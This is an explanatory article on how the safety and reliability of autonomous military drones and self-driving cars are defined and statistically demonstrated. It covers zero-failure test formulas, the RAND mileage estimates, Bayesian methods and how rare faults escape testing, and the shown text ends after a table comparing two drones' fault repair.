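# Safety and reliability of autonomous military vehicles, and the difficulty of testing them for rare failures

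## What does it mean for an autonomous military vehicle to be safe and reliable?

An autonomous military vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine that chooses its own actions to reach a goal people have set, without continuous human control. Armed forces are developing such vehicles to carry cargo, search the seabed, watch territory and fight beside crewed vehicles. Some weigh several tonnes, carry weapons and move among civilians. Before fielding one, an armed force has to judge how often it will go wrong and how much harm will follow. Testing supplies much of the evidence, but the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any affordable test programme. The armed force must also first decide what counts as "going wrong" for a machine that makes its own choices.

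### Remote control, automatic control and autonomy

A remotely piloted aircraft is uncrewed but not autonomous, because a pilot on the ground watches the camera pictures, works the controls over a radio link and makes the decisions. Automatic equipment does its task without a pilot, but the task is only a fixed response to a simple measurement. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of anti-lock brakes, which pump when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. Ordinary testing works well for such a device because there are few combinations of inputs to try.

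The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. An autonomous vehicle can work out courses of action that nobody listed in advance and select one. Artificial intelligence is one way to achieve this, but a vehicle that runs on a large set of hand-written rules, with no machine learning, can also be autonomous.

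A human is "in the loop" when the machine needs a person's approval to act, "on the loop" when a supervisor watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody oversees the decision. The amount of human involvement can change during a trip. The guidebook's example is a truck that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and signals a remote operator to steer it through.

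Autonomy in movement is also separate from autonomy in the use of weapons. US policy defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that navigates by itself but fires only when a person decides to does not meet this definition.

### Inside one uncrewed aircraft

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), the US Air Force envisions a fleet of semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. Suppose the pilot tells one drone to search a stretch of coast for a mobile radar and come back with fuel to spare.

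The aircraft first collects data from its cameras, radar, satellite-navigation receiver, gyroscopes, air-pressure probes and radio link, all of it slightly wrong and slightly late. Software then estimates the aircraft's position, speed and attitude by weighing satellite fixes against readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Satellite fixes do not drift, but an enemy can jam them. The gyroscopes and accelerometers need no outside signal, though their small errors accumulate by the minute. The software makes similar estimates for everything nearby, and labels each radar return as, for example, a ship or a light aircraft. It stores the results in a database that engineers call a world model, which the later steps use.

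Prediction software uses that model to estimate what will happen next, for example that the light aircraft, on its present course, will cross the drone's path in forty seconds. Planning software compares possible routes by fuel, distance from other traffic, exposure to enemy radar and how much coast each would cover, and picks one. Control software then adjusts the throttle and control surfaces many times a second to follow that route. The sensors measure how the drone moved, and the cycle repeats. Military testers usually call this cycle the observe, orient, decide, act loop, which was first developed to describe human decisions in war. Estimation and prediction both fall under "orient".

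The Department of Defense warns testers that delay, noise or poor calibration in one component can grow into a serious problem later in the loop, and that components that work individually can still fail together. The cause is hard to identify from the vehicle's behavior alone. If the drone passes too close to the light aircraft, the radar may have missed the aircraft, the software may have classified it as a bird or predicted its position wrongly, or the planner may have allowed a narrow gap.

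Sparrow and colleagues point out that the vehicle's world model can also cause failures, either because it is incorrect or because it is incomplete. An incorrect model might place a light aircraft two kilometres from its true position. An incomplete model lacks information that a decision needs, even if everything in it is true. For example, a car whose model includes wheel grip but not temperature or recent weather may brake badly on ice. The car may need another sensor, since more careful programming of the brakes will not fix this problem.

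Two separate software systems fly the aircraft. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps it in the air. Mission autonomy directs the flight software and chooses manoeuvres that carry out the human's broad instructions. Different companies may write the two systems. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, one of two aircraft that the Air Force has been considering for the first batch, while Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing mission autonomy for the programme. Test evidence for the two systems should be assessed separately, because a thousand hours of steady flight are weak evidence about how well the aircraft chooses where to go. A crash also does not necessarily reflect on the aircraft's tactical decisions. For example, a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity.

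### Safety, reliability and getting the job done

Fairley, Pyster and Squires, in *System Safety*, begin with safety as freedom from harm. No moving vehicle can offer that completely. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (also titled *System Safety*), has the more modest aim of acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". In its foreword, the Department of Defense commits itself to protecting people and property from accidents while it carries out its defence mission.

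Reliability is the probability that a vehicle performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. Mission effectiveness is how well it does its military job, and survivability is its ability to avoid or withstand attack. Live-fire tests help assess survivability. Under the rules in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, they cover how easily an enemy can hit a system and what a hit does to the people using it.

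A vehicle can have either safety or reliability without the other. A drone that flies its programmed route to the metre every time is reliable, but it is dangerous if that route crosses an airliner's path. A drone whose engine will not start is unreliable but harms nobody. Safety can also conflict with survival in combat, because navigation lights and a transponder, the radio beacon that reports an aircraft's position, help other pilots keep clear but also help an enemy aim.

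Doubtful sensor readings create a conflict between safety and reliability that is harder to resolve. Suppose that an aircraft's software judges ten harmless radar returns a minute, and that the aircraft turns for home whenever the software classes one as a collision danger. If one in a thousand of these judgements is a false alarm, independently of the rest, the aircraft will complete only about 30 per cent of its two-hour flights, which makes it safe but too unreliable to be useful. Engineers can make the alarm less sensitive, so that false alarms fall to one in a hundred thousand and the aircraft completes nearly 99 per cent of its flights. But the software will then miss more real aircraft or, in a ground vehicle, more people standing by the road.

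How far engineers can reduce detection errors depends on the problem. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects targets by their motion. It should find fast-moving vehicles easily, so if it performs poorly on them, it has a defect that can be fixed. With slow vehicles, wind causes false alarms even when the radar works correctly, and any setting that reduces false alarms also misses more real targets. A stationary vehicle against certain backgrounds may be impossible to detect with any design small and light enough to carry.

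Sparrow and colleagues suspect that a trade-off between false alarms and missed obstacles lay behind two crashes in which Tesla cars, in their semi-autonomous Autopilot mode, ran into stationary fire engines at 60 miles an hour. Radar on a moving car gives many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had the system ignore such returns and relied on the driver to avoid real obstacles. This explanation is provisional, because they wrote before the official investigations were complete. If it is right, the cars probably behaved as their designers intended.

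A better sensor or algorithm can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. Without such an improvement, reducing one tends to increase the other, so somebody has to decide how cautious the vehicle should be, and that decision is only partly technical. Excessive caution makes a civilian car slower and less comfortable, but soldiers can die if it makes a military vehicle turn back with their supplies. The level of caution that suits a truck on its home base may also be wrong for the same truck under fire.

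### From fault to mishap

The glossary in the Pentagon's guidebook does not define safety, failure or hazard, so definitions of accident terms have to come from other sources. In ordinary engineering use, a fault is a defect in a part or program, which can lie dormant for years, and a failure is the event in which the vehicle stops doing what it should. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a talk at a conference of defence engineers, gives the standard's definition of a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. A mishap is that event, provided the harm is unintentional, so an aircraft shot down by an enemy is a combat loss rather than a mishap.

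A hypothetical drone crash illustrates all four terms. A wrong constant in the drone's program is a fault. When the constant produces a false altitude on a steep descent, that is a failure. Flying low over a village with a false altitude is a hazard, and the crash is a mishap. Autonomous vehicles can also cause harm when nothing has broken and every program runs as written, as the Tesla crashes may illustrate, so counting component failures will miss such accidents.

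The standard defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The most severe category, "catastrophic", includes any mishap that could kill someone and, in the 2012 edition, any that could cost more than $10 million. The armed forces use a separate scale of cost and injury to grade accidents that have already happened, with Class A the most serious. The standard rates the risk of a catastrophic mishap as serious if the mishap is unlikely but possible in the life of one vehicle, and as medium if it is so unlikely that one may assume it will never happen to that vehicle. Only removing the hazard lowers the rating further. The rating of the worst hazards therefore depends on distinguishing "unlikely" from "practically never", and a new vehicle offers the least evidence for making that distinction.

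The failure rate measures reliability as the expected number of failures per hour or mile of operation. At one failure in 10,000 hours, a five-hour flight has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a failure. A fleet of a hundred such aircraft, each flying 400 hours a year, would have about four failures every year. Few commanders would accept that if each failure could kill people on the ground. Sparrow and colleagues note that the accepted chance of a catastrophic failure for munitions is typically below one in a million.

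A failure rate means little without an operating envelope, the conditions in which the designers expect the vehicle to work. (For road vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain.) For example, a failure rate measured in clear desert air is poor evidence about the same vehicle in dust. Test pilots define a crewed aircraft's envelope largely by physical quantities such as speed and height. An autonomous aircraft needs a second envelope that describes the situations it can handle: how much traffic there is, what the terrain looks like, whether the satellite signal is genuine, and whether people are near. Sparrow and colleagues call this the decision envelope, and it is much harder to define.

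### Meeting the specification, and suiting the job

Verification means checking that a vehicle meets its written specification. Validation means checking, in the most realistic environment testers can arrange, that the vehicle meets its users' real need. A vehicle can pass verification and fail validation because the specification may be wrong.

The Department of Defense illustrates the difficulty of writing requirements with a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. A requirement that the arm "shall not contact objects" would forbid it to grasp the tool. If the requirement instead lists the objects the arm must not touch, the arm can pass verification and still knock over something that nobody thought to list. No amount of testing against the list would reveal the mistake. Autonomous vehicles are prone to this problem because the people who write the requirements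 cannot know in detail what situations the vehicle will meet. Machine-learning developers also use the term "validation data", but they mean examples for tuning a model during its training, so a good score on that data does not validate a vehicle.

Armed forces also divide testing by purpose. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while the design can still change, and measure things like speed, response time and sensor error. In operational testing, typical users work with the vehicle under realistic conditions. An Air Force exercise in April 2026 somewhat resembled operational testing, though it was formally an experiment. Airmen from an operations unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew sorties with Anduril's YFQ-44A, the other aircraft under consideration.

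Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), operational testers judge whether a system is effective, suitable, survivable and, where it applies, lethal. "Suitable" means roughly that troops can use the system and keep it running in the field. System safety informs the judgements of effectiveness and suitability, along with security, ease of use and several other matters. A finding that a drone is operationally effective therefore does not establish that its worst failures are rare.

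### What goes when the operator goes

Much of a crewed aircraft's safety comes from the pilot handling situations that the specification doesn't cover. A pilot who sees a tractor on the runway aborts the landing, whether or not any engineer thought of tractors. Designers have always relied on this. The Department of Defense observes that the plans describing how a military system will operate leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them. Without a pilot, engineers have to turn each of those assumptions into a requirement, then software, then a test.

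Pilots also check their instruments against common sense. If the satellite receiver puts the aircraft forty kilometres inland but there is plainly sea below, the pilot discards the reading. An autonomous aircraft will do the same only if its designers built it to compare the two sources, and testers can vouch for that comparison only if they have tried it on contradictory readings. Because human operators can catch such errors, the guidebook treats them as an independent layer of protection. Removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, who must then show that no hazards remain. This is far harder than proving that a hazard exists, since a single accident is enough to prove that.

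Human operators are also fallible. US forces lose millions of dollars' worth of equipment and several lives to accidents every year, even with highly trained people at the controls. A human supervisor may also fail to prevent an accident, as happened in 2018 when an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver aboard. In missile defence, an operator may have too little time before impact to do much more than trust the machine blindly or refuse to trust it. If a design relies on a person to intervene, testers have to include cases in which that person is late or absent.

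## How much testing would prove a low failure rate?

The most direct way to show that a vehicle rarely fails is to run it for a long time and count its failures. The necessary length of the test depends on the failure rate people will accept and how sure they want to be that the vehicle meets it. A short formula relates these quantities, and it gives discouragingly long test times for any vehicle whose failures could kill.

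### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, and failures are independent of one another. The number of failures in T hours of testing then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k failures is (rT)^k e^(−rT) / k!. Setting k to zero gives e^(−rT), the probability that the vehicle completes the test without failing.

Testers want that chance to be small for a bad vehicle. Let r be the highest rate they would accept and C the confidence they want. A vehicle that fails at rate r or worse should then have a chance of at most 1 − C of a clean test, so e^(−rT) must not exceed 1 − C. Solving for T gives the minimum length of the test:

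T = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below the acceptable limit, the vehicle has to run without failure for about three times the average interval between failures at that limit, because −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3. The multiplier is 2.3 for 90 per cent confidence and 4.6 for 99 per cent. Raising the confidence from 90 to 99 per cent therefore only doubles the length of the test, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes a test ten times longer at any confidence level.

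Passing a test at 95 per cent confidence means that an unacceptable vehicle would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing so well. The probability that the vehicle is acceptable may not be 95 per cent, and to calculate it, testers also need an estimate of how likely the vehicle was to be acceptable before the test.

Under this rule, even a vehicle that is more reliable than the limit requires can easily fail the test. If it fails half as often as the limit allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing a test at 95 per cent confidence without a failure. A vehicle that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows will fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. A developer who expects to pass therefore needs a vehicle much better than the claim the test is meant to support.

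### Human drivers as the benchmark

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no deadlier, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. That distance is 2.996, the exact multiplier for 95 per cent confidence, divided by 1.09 per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock used the binomial distribution, which treats each mile as a separate trial, but the answer is the same for rates this small. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

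That is the least demanding of their calculations, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the fleet does have fatal crashes, the test must continue until there have been enough of them to estimate the rate reliably. The margin of error on a count of x deaths, as a share of the count, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of x, so a 20 per cent margin takes 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 400 years.

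Showing that the cars are better than people takes even longer if the improvement is modest. If they actually kill 20 per cent fewer people per mile, the difference would have an even chance of being statistically significant after 5 billion miles, or about 225 years. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles. If the true improvement is only 5 per cent, an 80 per cent chance takes 215 billion miles.

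| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

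Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before autonomous cars go on sale cannot by itself show whether they are safe enough. They considered even these distances optimistic because the calculations treat the death rate for human-driven cars as exactly known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They noted that testing would take fewer miles if it only had to show that the cars are no more than slightly worse than human drivers, provided the cars are in fact better.

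### One mishap in 100,000 flight hours

An air force might accept one serious mishap per 100,000 flight hours for a drone, a round number used here for illustration and not any aircraft's actual record. Under the rule, the drone would have to fly about 300,000 hours without a mishap. Ten aircraft flying 300 hours a year each would together fly 3,000 hours a year, so the test would take 100 years.

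If one mishap occurs during the test, the testers can still support the claim, but they need a longer test. The combined chance of zero or one mishap must now be no more than 5 per cent for a drone whose mishap rate is at the limit. By the Poisson formula, this requires about 474,000 hours, or 158 years for the ten aircraft. If two mishaps occur, it requires about 630,000 hours.

A real test programme for a new drone is more likely to produce about 1,000 hours without a mishap. At 95 per cent confidence, that shows only that the drone's mishap rate is below about one in 330 hours, a limit 300 times higher than the air force wants. The table gives the chance that drones of differing reliability would complete a test without a mishap.

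| True mishap rate | Clean after 1,000 hours | Clean after 10,000 hours | Clean after 300,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 37% | under 0.01% | practically nil |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 90% | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 99% | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 99.9% | 99% | 74% |

Flying a drone for 1,000 hours without a crash does little to show whether it meets the target crash rate or crashes ten times too often. A drone that meets the target would complete 99 per cent of such tests without a crash, and the worse drone would complete 90 per cent. A crash-free test is still useful because it rules out a very unsafe aircraft.

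Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The observer should put the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, that is a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000 and about a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000.

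A larger fleet would finish the test sooner. A thousand drones flying 300 hours a year each would log 300,000 hours in twelve months. But the test was meant to inform the decision to buy and fly those drones, which the air force would already have made. A target of one failure in 100,000 hours can therefore be tested in principle, but most of the evidence would arrive after fielding. Weapons are harder to test because munitions typically must have a less than one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure, and demonstrating that would take about three million trials without a failure.

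### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures depend on assumptions that a military test programme will struggle to meet. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for using the Poisson distribution on road vehicles. Two failures must practically never happen at the same moment, the expected number of failures must grow in proportion to the distance driven, and failures must be independent. ISO 21448, an international standard for driving systems that can cause harm without any component breaking, uses this distribution in a worked example about automatic emergency brakes that activate for no reason. The example uses the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions as its limit.

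Testers also have to run the vehicle in the conditions it will meet in service, in the same proportions. Suppose a drone's mission software fails once in a million hours in empty airspace but once in a thousand hours in busy airspace, where the drone will spend a tenth of its time. Its failure rate in service is about one in 10,000 hours. If testers fly 300,000 hours in empty airspace, they have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures, in which case they will conclude that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers could not work out a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software.

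Test hours are not independent when one hour resembles the next. Ten drones that fly the same route in the same fine week log their hours quickly, but those hours provide much less evidence than the same number spread over a year. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) modelled a safety monitor whose successes and failures might come in runs, and an assessor with some doubt about independence. As failure-free decisions accumulated, the confidence that the assessor could justify rose for a while and then fell, eventually towards zero, because an extremely long clean run became better evidence of a long spell of easy conditions than of a good monitor.

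Updates cause more trouble in practice than either of these. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the tests use the same version of the software as the claim. On a strict reading, every change therefore resets the count to zero, even a change made to improve safety. General Atomics changed the YFQ-42A's autopilot software after the crash of April 2026, so the hours from before the change are evidence about a program that the aircraft no longer runs. Even a small correction may justify restarting the count. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. Testers can only find out whether this has happened by running the repaired program for a long time.

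### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

For some systems the required failure rate is so low that no realistic fleet could demonstrate it. The usual example is civil aviation, where an airliner's most critical equipment must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defended this target as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure in any one critical system over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. They noted that military systems often have less strict safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed to defeat an enemy conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to avoid accidents.

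In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long such a demonstration would take. Their example was a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One computer on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing ten thousand computers at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

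Many engineers hoped to avoid a long test of the final program by using data from earlier repairs. When a program fails in testing, its programmers correct the fault, and it then runs longer before failing again. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these intervals to predict how reliable the program is now. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier NASA experiment. They assumed that the trend in the data would continue all the way to the required rate, an assumption that favors the method. To reach that rate, one program would have needed 23 faults removed, and finding the last of them alone would have taken 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

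Testers find the frequent faults early. The remaining faults rarely appear, so each takes longer to find than the one before, and correcting it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a command and control system. Between its 40th and its 130th failure, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared only once in 5,000 years of running.

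Running tests faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that takes one input a month could be tested to the required level in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control computer takes ten or more inputs every second, so tests on a single machine can hardly run faster than real time. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers right or wrong is correct.

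These results apply to drones less directly than people sometimes suppose. Butler and Finelli reserved the word "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in ten million hours. A target of one mishap in 100,000 hours is a hundred times less strict than that, and 10,000 times less strict than the airliner standard. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that others had wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They thought it absurd to apply one limit to every system. The failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. When a requirement is stricter than anyone can demonstrate, they saw three honest choices: field the system with limited confidence, do not field it, or accept a less strict requirement, at least at first, as an open political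 decision about risk.

### Adding what engineers already know

Besides flight hours, the decision to field a drone draws on what engineers have learned from inspecting the design, testing the parts and perhaps building similar aircraft. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in the estimate of the failure rate. It starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test, and updates them with the test results. If the prior already gives a high probability to low failure rates, a shorter test is enough.

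A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 90 per cent sure that this car meets its design goal" but not the exact shape of the whole prior. When failures are very rare, tests produce too little data to correct a badly chosen prior, so an arbitrary choice can determine the result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used a method that they call conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The mathematics then searches all the priors that agree with those beliefs, picks the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, and reports that conclusion. For a test with no failures, the worst case turns out to be simple. The engineer is sure to degree θ that the vehicle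 meets a demanding goal ε, and the sceptic supposes that, if it does not, its failure rate is only just worse than the acceptable limit p. Such a vehicle is the hardest kind of bad vehicle to catch. For 95 per cent confidence, the necessary distance is approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND problem. They set the acceptable limit at the human death rate and the goal at a hundredth of that rate. An engineer who began 90 per cent sure that the car met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death, and one who began only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million. Kalra and Paddock had calculated 275 million, which is about what the same formula gives for an engineer who began with roughly even odds.

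The drone has a limit of one mishap in 100,000 hours and a design goal a hundred times better. If an engineer starts 90 per cent sure that it meets the design goal, the formula requires about 75,000 hours without a mishap. The ten aircraft would need 25 years to fly them, which is much less than a century but still far too long for a test programme. An engineer who starts 10 per cent sure needs about 520,000 hours.

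The question is then whether anyone can justify being 90 per cent sure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety system that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify it by established methods. Confidence in a company's methods is harder to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no opinion of a development method, then sees it succeed on all of n projects, should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent therefore takes eight successes, each a vehicle that demonstrably met its own goal, and a new class of combat drone has no such record behind it.

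The method also requires much more driving after a failure. In the car example, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the formula of Zhao and colleagues, whereas the zero-failure rule, adjusted in the ordinary way for one death, requires only about 435 million. The difference arises because the engineer left open how far below the goal the car's death rate might be. A car that "meets the goal" could be so nearly perfect that it would practically never kill anyone, and a death is overwhelming evidence that the car is not that good. The increase would be smaller if the engineer could show that even good cars have some modest death rate.

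Zhao and colleagues used the same approach to relax the strict rule about updates. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, all of those miles count and no more driving is necessary. If they are 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start. The new version can need more because the engineers had a strong independent reason to trust the old one, whereas they have only a belief that the new one is probably at least as good. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

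### Incomplete records of failure

The calculation also needs a good record of what failed. A safety monitor that watches an autonomous vehicle can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but many logs record only that the monitor was wrong, not which error it made. Counting every error as "a failure" and applying the conservative method to the total might seem cautious.

Salako and Muhammad showed that this can be optimistic. Until a failure occurs, an assessor with a coarse log needs exactly as many correct decisions as one with a full log, but after a single failure the numbers differ. In one of their scenarios, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. To regain 95 per cent confidence, the assessor with the coarse log needed roughly 10 billion further correct decisions, while an assessor who took the type of error into account needed about 10 trillion.

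With weaker initial knowledge, no amount of further success was enough, because the assessor could not rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error. If the monitor then makes that error, a sceptic can conclude that it was not a good monitor and that its long clean record was luck. The remedy is evidence from similar monitors that even good ones occasionally make both kinds of error.

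Salako and Muhammad chose their target rates for illustration and did not convert decisions into miles or accidents, so the size of the gap should not be applied to a real vehicle. Logging the kind of failure as well as the count is still sound practice, but it takes more work than it might seem. If a vehicle brakes and no crash follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to tell whether it prevented a crash or was pointless.

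### Minor crashes as a stand-in for deaths

If deaths are too rare to count, testers could count crashes or injuries instead. Among human drivers, reported crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, and reported injuries about 71 times as common. As the RAND table shows, a fleet could demonstrate a human-like crash rate in 1.6 million miles if it had no crashes, and a 20 per cent improvement in 65 million. If a new car halves the rate of crashes and injuries, it seems natural to expect it to roughly halve the rate of deaths too.

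This works only if the new car has the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers, which it may not. Alcohol and speeding contribute to many fatal crashes by human drivers, while an autonomous car is never drunk but can misread a situation that any person would understand. A car could crash half as often as human drivers but have a software fault that kills somebody once in 50 million miles. Over a test of 65 million miles, it would have about 62 crashes, compared with about 124 for human drivers, a clear improvement. Yet the fault alone would make the car nearly twice as deadly as a human driver, and there is about a 27 per cent chance that the fault would kill nobody during the test.

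Proxies are better when they are close to the outcome that matters. Crashes that cause serious injury involve much the same speeds and forces as fatal ones, so a fall in them is stronger evidence about deaths than a fall in minor crashes. They are also rarer than minor crashes, so testing for them takes more miles, though still fewer than testing for deaths. People often do not report minor crashes, which makes comparisons with human drivers less reliable. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that accounts for unreported crashes and would double the human crash rate, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A company that records every minor crash will look worse than it should when compared with human drivers who do not.

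Developers also publish how often a human driver has to take over from the software. These "disengagements" are frequent enough to show a trend, and Zhao and colleagues argue that they are useful for planning a test programme but not as a basis for safety claims. A steady fall in disengagements may show that programmers are removing common faults, but it is poor evidence about rare ones.

For military drones, hard landings and near misses are the obvious proxies for more serious failures. Counting them may work well for flight autonomy, where a minor loss of control and a crash often have the same causes. Proxies are less suited to mission autonomy, because the software may mistake a fishing boat for a warship without first making smaller errors that testers could count.

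### What the civilian fleets can show

Road vehicles offer the best chance to check all this against experience, because their fleets are larger than any test fleet of drones. Google's self-driving cars (later Waymo) drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. They were in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which killed anyone. Kalra and Paddock describe an analysis that found the fleet might have fewer crashes that only damage property than human drivers do, but the analysis was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

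Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. At the rates Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers covering that distance would average about 38 reported crashes, 15 reported injuries and 0.2 deaths. Crashes and injuries are therefore common enough to reveal a large difference between a fleet and human drivers, but deaths are too rare. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have an 80 per cent chance of causing no deaths over that distance, and a fleet five times as deadly would still have a 34 per cent chance.

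The same calculation shows how far a fleet must drive before its death rate can be judged. Suppose Waymo's cars kill 80 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers. They would have about a 55 per cent chance of passing the zero-failure test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. Allowing one death raises the distance to 435 million miles and the chance of passing to 75 per cent, and allowing two raises them to about 580 million miles and 87 per cent. Testers must choose the distance beforehand, because a fleet that can keep driving until it passes gets extra chances to be lucky. An 80 per cent reduction in deaths would therefore become visible after a few hundred million miles, far sooner than the 11 billion needed for a 20 per cent reduction.

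Even a total of that size would combine results from many versions of the software, so it would reflect their average performance rather than that of the version now on the road. The human benchmark also has to cover the same kind of driving as the fleet. The national death rate includes motorcycles, which have about 20 times the overall rate, and covers country roads and highways as well as the city streets where a robotaxi may spend most of its time.

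Engineers have proposed many ways to reduce the number of test miles needed, including importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then adjusts the results for their true frequency. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed such proposals for assisted and automated driving. Several had promise, but each had gaps in its argument or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

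## Why do rare failures escape testing?

A vehicle's failure rate, which the calculations so far treat as one number, is the sum of small rates from individual faults, each with its own trigger. Two vehicles with the same total rate can respond very differently to testing, depending on how many faults contribute to it.

### The long tail

Before testing, two imaginary drones each fail about once in 1,000 flight hours. Drone A has ten hazards (situations that its software mishandles), each of which causes a failure once in 10,000 hours on average. Drone B has 10,000 hazards, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million hours on average. Both drones then go through a long test programme, and engineers perfectly repair every fault the first time it causes a failure.

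A hazard with rate r has a probability of e^(−rT) of causing no failure in T hours. If it causes none, nobody repairs it, and it still adds r to the drone's failure rate. The expected failure rate after T hours of testing and repair is the sum of these leftovers over all the hazards:

R(T) = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢT)

After 100,000 hours, rT is 10 for each of drone A's hazards, so each has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining. For drone B's hazards, rT is 0.01, so 99 per cent of them remain.

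| Test hours | Drone A: faults repaired | Drone A: average hours between failures | Drone B: faults repaired | Drone B: average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 2,700 | 10 | 1,001 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 22 million | 100 | 1,010 |
| 1 million | 10 | practically unlimited | 950 | 1,105 |
| 10 million | 10 | practically unlimited | 6,300 | 2,700 |

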